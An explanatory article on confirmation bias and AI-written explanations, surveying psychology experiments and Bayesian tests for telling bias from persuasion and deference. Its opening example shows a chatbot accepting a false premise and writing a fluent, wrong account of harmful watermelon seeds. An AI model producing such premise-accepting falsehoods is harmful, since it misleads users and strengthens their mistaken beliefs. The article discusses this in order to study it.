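# Confirmation bias and language-model explanations: testing whether explanations that contradict the correct label strengthen prior beliefs

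## What the claim says, and the psychology behind it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give evidence more weight because it agrees with what one already believes. Psychologists have documented it for decades, mostly by showing people studies, news articles and arguments written by humans. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such arguments on request, including explanations of why a news or health claim is true or false. Some of these explanations defend the wrong answer, and the worry is that they will make readers who already believe it more convinced.

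The belief that watermelon seeds are harmful to eat is false. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025), a paper on how models respond to slanted questions, gives the correct answer, which is that the seeds pass through the digestive system. Suppose a reader half remembers a childhood warning and thinks it 60 percent likely that the seeds do harm. She asks a chatbot, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?", which the same paper lists as an example of a misleading prompt. The chatbot accepts the premise and produces a fluent paragraph about seeds that swell in the gut and block it. After reading it, she is 80 percent sure that the seeds are harmful.

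Her 60 percent is her *prior belief*, how likely she thought the claim was before she saw the explanation. The *correct label* is the verdict, true or false, that researchers treat as settled. They usually take it from professional fact-checkers. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. An *explanation* is text in which a language model gives reasons for calling a claim true or false. The paragraph about swelling seeds is a *wrong-way explanation* because it argues against the correct label, and it is *congruent* because it argues for what she already believed. Her move from 60 to 80 percent is *reinforcement*, which means any growth in confidence in a prior belief, whatever the cause.

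A reader can start out right or wrong, and the explanation can point the right way or the wrong way. That gives four cases.

| | Explanation supports the correct label | Wrong-way explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Prior belief is right** (she thinks the seeds are harmless) | Congruent: a correct belief gains support | The explanation may talk her out of a correct belief |
| **Prior belief is wrong** (she thinks the seeds do harm) | A correction: the explanation may repair the mistake | **Congruent, and the case that worries people most: a mistaken belief gains support** |

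In the bottom right cell, nothing in the exchange contradicts the reader's mistake. Reinforcement there could come from confirmation bias or from ordinary persuasion. If someone with no opinion about watermelon seeds would have moved just as far after reading the same paragraph, then the explanation persuaded the reader and her prior belief had nothing to do with it. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with other readers or other explanations.

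### The bias itself

In a review of the experimental literature, Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, used the term for seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand". That covers two activities. A person can go looking for agreeable evidence, or can meet evidence of both kinds and treat the agreeable part more kindly. The second activity matters more for explanations, because in most experiments the researcher decides what the participant reads. (In daily life the two mix, as the wording of the watermelon question shows.)

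Nickerson took confirmation bias to be unwitting. A defence lawyer selects favourable evidence on purpose, whereas a biased reader does so without noticing. She may still consider evidence against her belief, but be less receptive to it and quicker to discredit it or explain it away.

A person can show confirmation bias without having a stake in the answer. Nickerson separated motivated bias, where people protect a belief they want to keep, from an unmotivated kind that appears even when they have no reason to care. His examples of the unmotivated kind include a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The experimenter shows a participant the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asks for the rule that produced them. People often guess "successive even numbers" and then test the guess by proposing more successive even numbers. If the real rule is any three increasing numbers, the experimenter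 says yes to every test, and the participant never learns that the guess was wrong. The bias can therefore affect a belief about watermelon seeds, even though few people care deeply about them.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the experiment that most shaped this field, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one appearing to show that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the student first saw a card with only the result, then a fuller account of the method, with criticisms and replies. After each, the students rated how far their own views had changed, and after the fuller account they also rated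 the quality of the research. All ratings ran from −8 to 8.

Both sides preferred the study that agreed with them. Supporters of the death penalty rated the conduct of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and that of the opposing study at −1.6, while opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. They also reported polarization, meaning that the two groups moved further apart after reading the same mixed evidence. Supporters reported an overall shift of 1.5 points toward the death penalty, and opponents reported a shift of 1.7 points away from it.

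After seeing only a study's result, each side reported moving in the direction of the evidence, even when it was unwelcome. Opponents of the death penalty reported shifting 0.4 points toward it after seeing the pro-deterrence finding. After reading the details and criticisms of the same study, they reported a shift of 0.9 points the other way. The extra text may have given them material to argue with, though the experiment cannot establish that.

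Later work supports the first result much better than the second. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people and found nearly the same pattern of ratings, with an average difference of about half a point from the original. They nevertheless rejected the original conclusion about polarization, because every student in the 1979 experiment read both studies, which left no control group for comparison. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, participants on both sides moved toward the position the evidence supported.

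Another objection is that the Stanford students estimated their own change of mind, which people can misjudge. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, ran four studies and found substantial biased assimilation, along with polarization in participants' own reports of how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, however, no replication that compared attitudes before and after the reading had found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, report that mixed evidence does push some people from a moderate position to an extreme one, but infrequently, and that some apparent polarization is just people with no view forming one. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue on theoretical grounds that even real polarization is consistent with unbiased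 weighing of evidence.

The remaining finding is that people give lower ratings to a study they dislike but may still shift toward its conclusion. An experiment that measures only whether readers found a model's explanation convincing will therefore capture their judgment of the explanation but may miss a change in their beliefs.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Explanations may also make a belief last. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave Stanford students case studies of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to a risk-taking test. The successful man was the risk-taker for half the students and the cautious one for the other half. After the students had worked out the apparent relationship between risk-taking and success, the experimenters told some of them that the cases were fictitious, that other students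 had received the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the experiment knew the true relationship.

That ought to have returned the students to where they began. In the first experiment, with 70 students, everyone who saw the cases also wrote an explanation of the pattern, and the debriefing barely dented their beliefs. The second experiment isolated the explanation. Sixty students, ten to a condition, estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option on new test items. The gap between the students who had seen opposite patterns shows how much influence the invented cases still had:

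| Condition | Gap between the two groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No debriefing, no written explanation | 80.6 |
| Debriefing after a written explanation | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no written explanation | 36.0 |

Students in both groups tended to keep their beliefs after the debriefing, more so when they had explained them. Anderson and colleagues reasoned that a causal story becomes independent of the data that prompted it. Once a student has pictured a brave firefighter running into a burning building, that picture still makes the theory plausible after the case studies have been discredited. In *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, a later paper on the same phenomenon, Anderson and New pointed to how readily causal arguments come to mind.

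The analogy between this experiment and chatbots has two weak points. The students wrote the explanations themselves, and making up a reason may fix a belief more firmly than reading one does. They also had little attachment to any view about firefighters beforehand. The experiment therefore concerns whether a newly acquired belief persists, not whether people give extra weight to evidence that suits an old one. The finding suggests that a later correction might not fully undo the effect of the paragraph about swelling seeds on the watermelon reader. It doesn't show whether her prior belief of 60 percent made that paragraph more effective.

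### Corrections and the backfire effect

If people discount unwelcome evidence, a correction might fail or even strengthen their belief in the falsehood. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, named this strengthening the "backfire effect". In their first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war in words that could suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some participants' articles also described an official report that found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. Among conservatives, 64 percent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had such weapons, compared with 32 percent of those who did not read it. Among everyone else, the figures were 13 percent with the correction and 22 percent without it.

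Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against unwelcome information and can end up with more arguments for their own side than they started with. However, the two conditions included only 33 conservatives. When the researchers ran a modified version the following spring, the correction made conservatives more likely to accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

Larger studies then mostly failed to find the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 issues, chosen because backfire seemed likely, and no correction backfired. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to replicate an earlier finding that correcting vaccine myths backfired. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), Nyhan notes that he and Reifler saw backfire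 in two of their five original studies, but he now calls such effects "extremely rare in practice". He argues that false beliefs persist largely because corrections seldom reach the people who need them, and because the effects of corrections fade while politicians and partisan media keep repeating the falsehood.

People may treat the two sides' facts differently even when backfire is absent. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood and Porter said their participants were especially glad to accept a correction that contradicted the other political side. This difference fits confirmation bias, but it is far milder than backfire because participants still moved toward the facts.

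Researchers still disagree about how much corrections help, at least on science topics. A meta-analysis of 75 studies found an average benefit of about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, attribute that null result to averaging two distinct kinds of effect together. Chan and Albarracin (2025) responded to this criticism of their meta-analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The dispute is over whether corrections help a little or a lot, and finding little benefit is very different from finding that corrections backfire.

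All of this research concerns the bottom left cell of the four-case table, where the reader's prior is wrong and the explanation points to the right answer. It gives good reason to doubt that people routinely harden their views when shown the facts. This evidence doesn't cover the cell to the right, where the explanation supports the reader's mistaken belief instead of challenging it.

### Why language models raise the question again

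A language model can write a readable case for either verdict in seconds and at very little cost, whereas Lord and colleagues had to invent their two studies by hand and newspapers have to pay people to write articles. Gong and colleagues used a language model to write two kinds of explanation for the same claims. Content explanations dealt with a claim's wording, and social explanations with its source and how it spread. The two kinds can support opposite verdicts, each with what sounds like a reason. Their example is the statement that the COVID-19 pandemic has "deeply shaken our world" and stirred fear and sorrow. A content explanation might label the statement misleading because misinformation often uses emotive language, while a social explanation might label it true because trusted health forums have shared it widely.

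People may find explanations reassuring when they support their existing views. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) cites an earlier study by Morrison and colleagues, in which participants' comments suggested that explanations gave them confidence by supporting their own assessment, whether or not it was correct. The survey *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that users may examine a false statement less closely when it fits what they believe. Neither the comments nor the warning measures a change in belief, though. The most direct test so far, by Gong and colleagues, found no strong evidence of an effect specific to conflicting explanations (two shown together that argue for opposite verdicts).

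According to Nickerson's review, an observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a chatbot would write an equally smooth paragraph whether or not watermelon seeds did harm, the paragraph's smoothness is not evidence, and the reader should stay at 60 percent. The facts in the paragraph might still count as evidence if she can check them, and so might the chatbot's verdict if it is usually right about such things. But people often consider only how well the evidence fits their hypothesis, and not how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false. A wrong-way explanation shows the reader how the evidence fits the hypothesis, but leaves her to consider the alternative herself.

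## Telling confirmation bias apart from persuasion, deference and sound reasoning

To judge whether the watermelon reader's move from 60 to 80 percent shows bias, we need to know how far an unbiased person with the same prior belief would have moved after reading the chatbot's paragraph. We can calculate this using probability theory if we can estimate how strong the paragraph is as evidence.

### A formula for changing one's mind

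Bayes' rule is the standard mathematical account of how a belief should change in response to evidence, and is simplest when written in odds. A belief of 0.8 (80 percent) that a claim is true means odds of 4 to 1, because 0.8 divided by 0.2 is 4. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) uses the odds form of the rule, in which the odds after seeing the evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the belief, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

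Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With one extra term, *w*, for the weight a reader gives to the explanation, the rule becomes:

> log-odds after = log-odds before + *w* × log(likelihood ratio)

A reader with *w* = 1 follows Bayes' rule exactly. A reader shows confirmation bias when *w* is larger for explanations that support her prior belief (congruent) than for explanations that argue against it (incongruent). Someone who gives every explanation a weight of 0.5 is cautious but doesn't favour her own side. Studies of simple perceptual and numerical judgements also measure the bias as a difference between weights. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, for instance, measures it as the weight people give to later evidence that agrees with their first choice, minus the weight they give to later evidence that disagrees.

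Suppose one reader gives a claim a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. Both read an explanation arguing that the claim is true, with a likelihood ratio of 2. (A bare verdict from a source that is right two times in three has the same strength, since 2/3 divided by 1/3 is 2.) If both readers are unbiased, the first reader's odds double from 4 to 8 and her belief rises to 0.89. The second reader's odds double from 1/4 to 1/2 and his belief rises to 0.33. Both readers' log-odds rise by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The explanation strengthened the first reader's prior belief, even though she treated it exactly as he did.

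If both readers now give congruent text a weight of 1.5 and incongruent text a weight of 0.5, the first ends at 0.92 and the second at 0.26. Both still move toward the explanation, so neither result looks odd by itself. Only a comparison of their movements, 1.04 and 0.35 in log-odds, reveals the bias.

The watermelon reader's odds rose from 1.5 to 4, a factor of about 2.7. She might be an unbiased reader of an explanation with a ratio of 2.7, or a biased reader with a weight of about 1.4 and an explanation with a ratio of 2. Her change in odds shows only the combined effect of weight and strength. A second reader who started at 40 percent would help, because that reader should reach 64 percent if both give the explanation the same weight and see the same strength in it.

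### Two explanations of equal strength

Showing both sides at once makes the bias easier to see. Suppose the same two readers see two equally strong but conflicting explanations, one for "true" with a ratio of 2 and one for "false" with a ratio of 1/2. An unbiased reader adds 0.69 to their log-odds, subtracts 0.69 and ends with the same belief. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the reader at 0.8 gains 1.04 from the congruent explanation, loses 0.35 to the other and ends at 0.89. The reader at 0.2 does the reverse and ends at 0.11. The gap between them grows from 60 to 78 points, even though they read the same material.

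This test requires the two explanations to be about equally strong, but we don't need to know their exact strengths. If the explanation for "true" had a ratio of 4 and the other still had 1/2, their joint ratio would be 2, and the unbiased readers would move to 0.89 and 0.33 as before. Someone who looked only at the reader who started at 0.8 would then mistake the effect of unequal explanations for confirmation bias. The experiment therefore needs readers on both sides of the question, and the sign of confirmation bias is that their beliefs move apart.

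### What the rival hypotheses predict

Persuasion, in its simplest form, moves every reader by the same amount in log-odds, whatever she believed before.

Deference means accepting a verdict because a machine gave it. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, fitted several rules to the beliefs of people who received advice from an AI system. One of them, the Contraction Rule, describes partial deference well. Under this rule, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and a fixed belief tied to the recommendation. For one of the experiment's two recommendations, the best fit gave 70 percent of the weight to the old belief and 30 percent to a belief of 0.85. A reader who started at 0.8 would barely move, while a reader who started at 0.2 would jump to about 0.40.

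Anchoring on a first answer is harder to tell from confirmation bias. Committing to an answer may make people surer of it, whatever they read next. *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* includes competing models of the two effects. One gives separate weights to confirmatory and disconfirmatory evidence, and the other adds the same boost to the chosen option however strong the later evidence is. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* separates a shifted starting point from a selective gain for evidence that agrees with the first choice, and counts only the gain as a clear case of confirmation bias.

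The table applies the four hypotheses to readers who start at 0.8 or 0.2 and see an explanation with a ratio of 2. Confirmation bias uses weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and anchoring adds a boost of 0.35. Deference uses the mixture just described, mirrored for the opposite verdict.

| Situation | Persuasion | Deference | Confirmation bias | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement toward what the explanation argues, in log-odds** | | | | |
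| Prior right, explanation supports the correct label (congruent) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Prior right, wrong-way explanation | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prior wrong, explanation supports the correct label | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Prior wrong, wrong-way explanation (congruent) | 0.69 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| **Movement toward the reader's own prior belief, in log-odds** | | | | |
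| Two conflicting explanations of equal strength | 0 | 0, if the system takes no side | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| No explanation, second rating only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

The correct label doesn't affect these predictions. A reader responds to whether the text agrees with her, so under all four hypotheses a congruent wrong-way explanation moves her as far as an equally strong congruent explanation that is correct. In practice the two are rarely equally strong, because an explanation for the correct label can draw on real facts. A researcher who compares them may therefore be comparing weak arguments with strong ones.

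Confirmation bias and anchoring produce identical numbers in the first four rows. One way to distinguish them is to have people rate the claim twice without reading anything in between, because their ratings would change only under anchoring. Another is to vary the strength of the explanation. If the ratio rises from 2 to 4, the gap between congruent and incongruent movement doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 under confirmation bias but stays at 0.69 under anchoring.

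### The interaction test

A regression can run the whole comparison at once. The researcher first works out how far each reader moved toward what the explanation argued. From this she removes the average drift of people with similar priors who saw no explanation. She then fits:

> movement = b₀ + b₁ × prior + b₂ × direction + b₃ × (prior × direction)

Here *prior* is +1 for a reader who leaned toward "true" and −1 for one who leaned toward "false". *Direction* is +1 if the explanation argued for "true" and −1 if it argued for "false". Their product is +1 when the explanation is congruent and −1 when it is incongruent. The coefficient b₀ is therefore the average persuasion, and b₃, the interaction, is half the difference between congruent and incongruent movement. With the table's numbers, b₃ is 0 for persuasion, −0.43 for deference, +0.35 for confirmation bias, and 0 for anchoring once the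 drift is gone.

The outcome has to be movement toward what the explanation argues. Suppose a researcher uses movement toward "true" instead, which may seem more natural. An explanation for "false" now pushes the outcome down, the signs flip in half the cases, and confirmation bias turns up in b₁ while b₃ comes out at exactly zero. Someone who tested only the interaction would miss the bias entirely. (Even with the right outcome, detecting an interaction usually takes many more participants than detecting average persuasion.)

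A value of b₃ near zero does not distinguish persuasion from some forms of deference. A person who ignores the reasons but treats the model as right two times in three will also move by 0.69 every time. To test whether the reasons had any effect, some participants need to see the verdict without an explanation.

### Two experiments with AI advice

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose results could be mistaken for strong evidence of confirmation bias. Eighty-one people each read eight descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a two- or three-sentence message, which they believed came from an AI system, giving a diagnosis and a reason for it. The researchers had written these messages, and half agreed with the participant's choice. After agreement, confidence rose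 by 0.96 points and participants changed their diagnosis in 1.2 percent of trials. After contradiction, confidence fell by only 0.09 points, but participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference could explain the changes of diagnosis. They argue that it can't explain the lopsided confidence ratings, because an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence from contradiction as she gains from agreement.

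That would hold if both ratings referred to the same diagnosis, but a participant who switched was rating her new diagnosis. Suppose an unbiased person gives her first choice a probability of 0.5 and each of two alternatives 0.25, and the AI's reasons favour one diagnosis by a ratio of 3. If they favour her choice, her confidence in it rises to 0.75. If they favour an alternative, her original choice drops to 0.33 and the alternative rises to 0.5, so she switches and reports the same confidence as before. An unbiased person can therefore produce the pattern in the experiment, where confidence ratings rise sharply after agreement and stay level after contradiction.

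The participants who kept their diagnosis offer a better comparison. Contradiction lowered their confidence by 0.36 points, much less than the 0.96 gained after agreement. However, these were the people whom contradiction affected least, while the gain after agreement is an average over nearly everyone. Asking all participants afterwards how likely their *original* diagnosis was, even if they had abandoned it, would have removed this problem. The experiment also had no condition without advice, so some of the gain may come from rating the same case twice. The results do count against complete deference, because people who just adopted the machine's answer should have ended up equally confident either way, whereas participants averaged 5.42 after agreement and 4.34 after contradiction.

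Kovach and colleagues found nearly the opposite of confirmation bias. Their 377 participants each viewed 160 photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. A bonus rewarded accurate beliefs. The over-21 message was 2.75 times as likely to appear for people who were over 21 as for people who were not, so its likelihood ratio is 2.75 if it counts as evidence independent of what the participant saw in the photograph.

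When that message contradicted people whose priors were 0.10 or less, their average belief rose from 0.025 to 0.318. An unbiased reader starting at 0.025 would have reached only about 0.07. When the message agreed with people whose priors were above 0.62, their average updating was indistinguishable from zero, although an unbiased reader starting at 0.7 would have risen to 0.87. In the regression, this pattern would produce a large negative b₃.

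The log-odds formula describes real people only roughly. Kovach and colleagues tested a generalised version, originally from the economist David Grether, that puts a separate weight on the prior belief. The fitted weights were 0.78 on the prior and 0.51 on the advice, and the model captured 42 percent of the predictable variation in people's answers. The Contraction Rule captured 91 percent, as did a rule in which people keep their belief if it already fits the recommendation and otherwise move part of the way to 50 percent. The formula is still useful for defining what an unbiased reader would do, but a weight estimated from it need not correspond to anything in a reader's mind.

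The two experiments differ in whether the advice included reasons, which might matter for explanations. The photograph task gave participants only a label, and someone who already thinks a face looks over 21 learns little from "More likely Over 21". The diagnosis task supplied a reason that a participant might not have considered, so even advice they agreed with could tell them something new. Neither experiment varied whether the advice came with reasons, so the idea that reasons matter remains a guess.

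### Ceilings and noisy answers

A belief scale stops at 100 percent, so readers who already agree with an explanation have less room to move toward it. The unbiased readers in the first example moved by the same amount in log-odds, but on the raw scale the one who agreed moved 9 percentage points and the one who disagreed moved 13. Someone analyzing raw points would conclude that the explanation worked better on the reader who disagreed. This ceiling can hide a real confirmation bias or make it look like deference.

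Log-odds remove the compression but become infinite at 0 and 100 percent, so researchers usually replace these answers with slightly less extreme ones. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, used 0.5 and 99.5 percent. With that choice, a reader who moves a slider from 99 to 100 shifts by 0.70 in log-odds, as much as the full effect of an explanation with a ratio of 2. A few such readers could change the result, so it is worth checking whether the finding holds on both scales and with different replacement values.

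Tappin and colleagues also dropped trials in which a participant was already at the end of the scale and the new information pointed further the same way, because the participant could not move toward the information. These made up about 3 percent of trials in their first study. But in a test for confirmation bias, this rule removes the most committed readers only when the evidence is congruent. Dropping all of these readers' trials, whichever way the evidence points, keeps the comparison fair.

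Regression to the mean is a separate problem, caused by noise in people's answers. Someone whose settled belief is 0.7 may report 0.8 on one occasion and 0.7 on the next. If researchers group people by their first answer, the high group's second answers will tend to be lower and the low group's will tend to be higher, even if nobody reads anything in between.

Suppose this reader sees a congruent explanation with a ratio of 2 and gives it a weight of 1. Her belief moves from 0.7 to 0.82, but because she first reported 0.80, she seems to have moved only 0.02. A reader on the other side, who reported 0.2 when his settled belief was 0.3, moves to 0.46 and seems to have more than doubled his belief, so unbiased persuasion looks like deference. Even readers who give congruent explanations a weight of 1.5 and incongruent ones a weight of 0.5 would appear to move further toward the incongruent explanation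 (0.89 in log-odds, against 0.50). This kind of noise makes confirmation bias harder to detect, so a null result from an experiment with a single rough measure of prior belief is weak evidence that the bias is absent.

Tappin and colleagues addressed this problem by rerunning their first study with the new information hidden, so any change between the two ratings had to come from noise. The link they were studying between reasoning style and accurate updating did not appear in this control group. Asking several questions about each belief also helps. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* used several items for each measure on the grounds that single questions are often unreliable and that earlier work had linked them to apparent backfire effects.

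### When distrust is reasonable

Even if an experiment avoids all these problems and b₃ is still positive, readers may have had good reason to move further for congruent explanations, because the likelihood ratio depends on what a reader already knows. A nurse who knows that watermelon seeds pass straight through the gut will spot the false step in the paragraph about swelling and blockage, so for her its ratio is close to 1. Someone without that knowledge may sensibly read the same paragraph as modest evidence. Because the nurse is also the one who doubts the claim, the data show the doubter barely moving and the believer moving further, as confirmation bias predicts, although both have a weight of 1.

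Jern and colleagues illustrate the point with a chess game. Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly, because their different beliefs about who is playing white make the same board support opposite conclusions. If they agreed about who had which colour, different prior opinions of Smith's ability could not justify changing those opinions in opposite directions.

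They apply the idea to Lord and colleagues' death penalty experiment. A student might assume that researchers tend to find what they already believe and that most experts disagree with her. She can then attribute an unwelcome study's findings to the researchers' leanings, and treat findings that support her view as informative because the researchers probably expected the opposite result. Students on both sides could reason like this and move further apart in their views. We don't know whether any of the Stanford students reasoned this way, because nobody asked them what they assumed about researchers.

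In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst accepts that predictable polarization can be rational, but not for this reason. On standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational whatever a person's background beliefs, because if she can foresee that her reading will on average make her surer, she should already be surer. Dorst argues that predictable polarization can be rational only when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the rational response to it isn't obvious. A chatbot's free-text argument is often ambiguous in this sense, so using one is a realistic way to study how beliefs change but a poor way to detect irrationality.

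Distrusting a source is also different from giving its message too little weight. Suppose a reader thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be good (right 90 percent of the time) or useless (right half the time), and she is 80 percent sure of a claim. If the chatbot agrees with her, she should raise her probability that it is good from 50 to 60 percent. If it disagrees, she should lower it to 34 percent. But its first verdict is equally strong evidence about the claim either way, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, because she initially gave the chatbot a 70 percent chance of being right about any claim. She can therefore reasonably trust a chatbot less for contradicting her, but she should still give that first verdict full weight. After the contradiction, she has less reason to believe its later verdicts, so an experiment that shows people many explanations from one chatbot should record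 whether the earlier ones agreed with them.

Political experiments face the same difficulty, because people's politics correlate with what they have read and heard. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two common designs, which switch either a study's conclusion or the party endorsing it. Each switch changes other things that affect reasoning besides political motivation. For example, a result that offends a reader's politics often also contradicts facts she thinks she knows.

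In *Bayesian or biased?* the same researchers tried to fix the strength of the evidence in advance. About 500 Americans rated 16 political statements taken from fact-checking sites, and after each one saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that this signal was right two times in three. Later they rated the statements again. A participant who was 60 percent sure a statement was true and then saw TRUE should have ended at 75 percent, and the researchers measured how far each answer fell from that kind of benchmark. A second study, with about 1,000 people, left the accuracy unstated and asked participants to estimate it. Someone who started at 70 percent and saw TRUE should have reached about 90 percent if they judged the signals 80 percent accurate, but only about 74 percent if they judged them 55 percent accurate.

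There was little evidence of political bias in either study. Participants did not systematically change their beliefs too much in response to news that favoured their party, or too little in response to unfavourable news. In the second study they changed their beliefs much less than the benchmark for both kinds of news, which is caution rather than bias. The statements were partisan but did not concern entrenched disputes such as gun control, and Tappin and colleagues warn against extending the result to those.

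If researchers ask a reader how reliable a source is and she rates it as unreliable *because* it contradicts her, her biased rating goes into the benchmark, and her later belief will look consistent with that benchmark. An experimenter can guard against this by asking her, before she knows the topic or the verdict, how often the chatbot is right. The assumption about strength matters because, as Kovach and colleagues explain, researchers can make almost any change of belief fit Bayes' rule if they place no limits on how reliable a person may think the advice is in each case. The exceptions are changes from a starting belief of exactly 0 or 100 percent.

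None of this gives a likelihood ratio for a paragraph of prose. Tappin and colleagues chose one-word signals partly because verbal arguments don't translate easily into their framework. One substitute is to show each explanation to people with no view on the claim and measure its strength by how far their beliefs move on average. That would put the explanations on a common scale, though it would still underestimate how weak the seeds paragraph looks to a nurse.

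*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) avoids needing to know the strength of the evidence by varying the order in which people receive it. In the formula, pieces of evidence add up, so their order makes no difference to an unbiased reader. Suppose a reader with no view receives a fact in favour of a claim, with a ratio of 4, and an explanation against it, with a ratio of 1/2. She should finish at 0.67 whichever comes first. If she halves the weight of anything that contradicts her current belief, she finishes at 0.74 when the fact comes first and at 0.50 when the explanation does. Everyone has the same information by the end, and the order is random, so differences in background knowledge can't produce the gap.

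Little and Nunnari used real American ballot propositions. In their first experiment, participants learned which party's supporters backed a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. As in many earlier studies, participants rated reasons that suited their existing view as more persuasive, but the order had no detectable effect of the kind that partisan bias predicts. In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. People who had to defend the proposition said more often that they would vote for it than people who had to attack it. The difference was about 7 percent when they learned their side after reading the information and nearly 12 percent when they learned it first.

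Order can matter for other reasons, since people remember the beginning and end of a sequence better than the middle. Still, the contrast between the two experiments suggests that having to defend a position biases reading more than learning that one's own side holds it. A reader who asks a chatbot for help winning an argument may therefore respond differently from one who only wants to know whether the seeds are safe, and an experiment that gives everyone the neutral task could miss the effect.

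## How explanations come to point the wrong way, and how to choose them for an experiment

Every test described so far needs explanations that argue for the wrong answer. A researcher can collect a model's real mistakes, instruct a model to defend the wrong answer, limit the information the model receives, or ask it a question that assumes the wrong answer. Each method produces a different kind of text, so a result from one may not hold for another.

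### Wrong verdicts and bad reasons

A model may reach the wrong verdict and give reasons that support it, as the chatbot did when it told the watermelon reader that the seeds swell in the gut. This is a wrong-way explanation. A model may also reach the right verdict for bad reasons. If the chatbot had said that the seeds are harmless because stomach acid dissolves them within minutes, it would have been wrong about digestion, but the explanation would not be wrong-way because it would still support the correct verdict.

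Researchers may call both of these "incorrect explanations", but a model that usually reaches the right verdict can still give poor reasons for it. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares how models and human experts reason about misleading scientific claims. Qwen3-32B did best at reaching the expected verdict, but GPT-5's reasoning was closer to the experts'. Some departures from the experts' reasoning were valid alternative arguments, while others had inadequate support in the evidence or none.

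In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested how incorrect explanations affect people when the AI's answer is correct. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with any help their group received, then six more alone. Afterwards they described each style in their own words. One group of 40 had no help. The other three groups saw correct classifications from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either without an explanation, with a correct explanation or with an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations mentioned features visible in the photograph but gave the characteristics of a different style from the one in the classification.

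| Help received | Correct with help (%) | Correct afterwards, alone (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| Verdict only | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Verdict and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Verdict and incorrect explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

The reasoning score is a language model's grade of the written descriptions, and two human coders largely agreed with it. Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that incorrect explanations damage both later performance and reasoning is stronger than their evidence. While they had help, people with incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones. Once they worked alone, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the data did not support the prediction that incorrect explanations would harm later performance.

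The incorrect-explanation group had significantly lower reasoning scores than only one other group, the people who saw the verdict alone. Comparing the incorrect-explanation group with people who read correct explanations isolates the effect of the false content. That gap was 5.4 points, and chance could plausibly account for it (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons).

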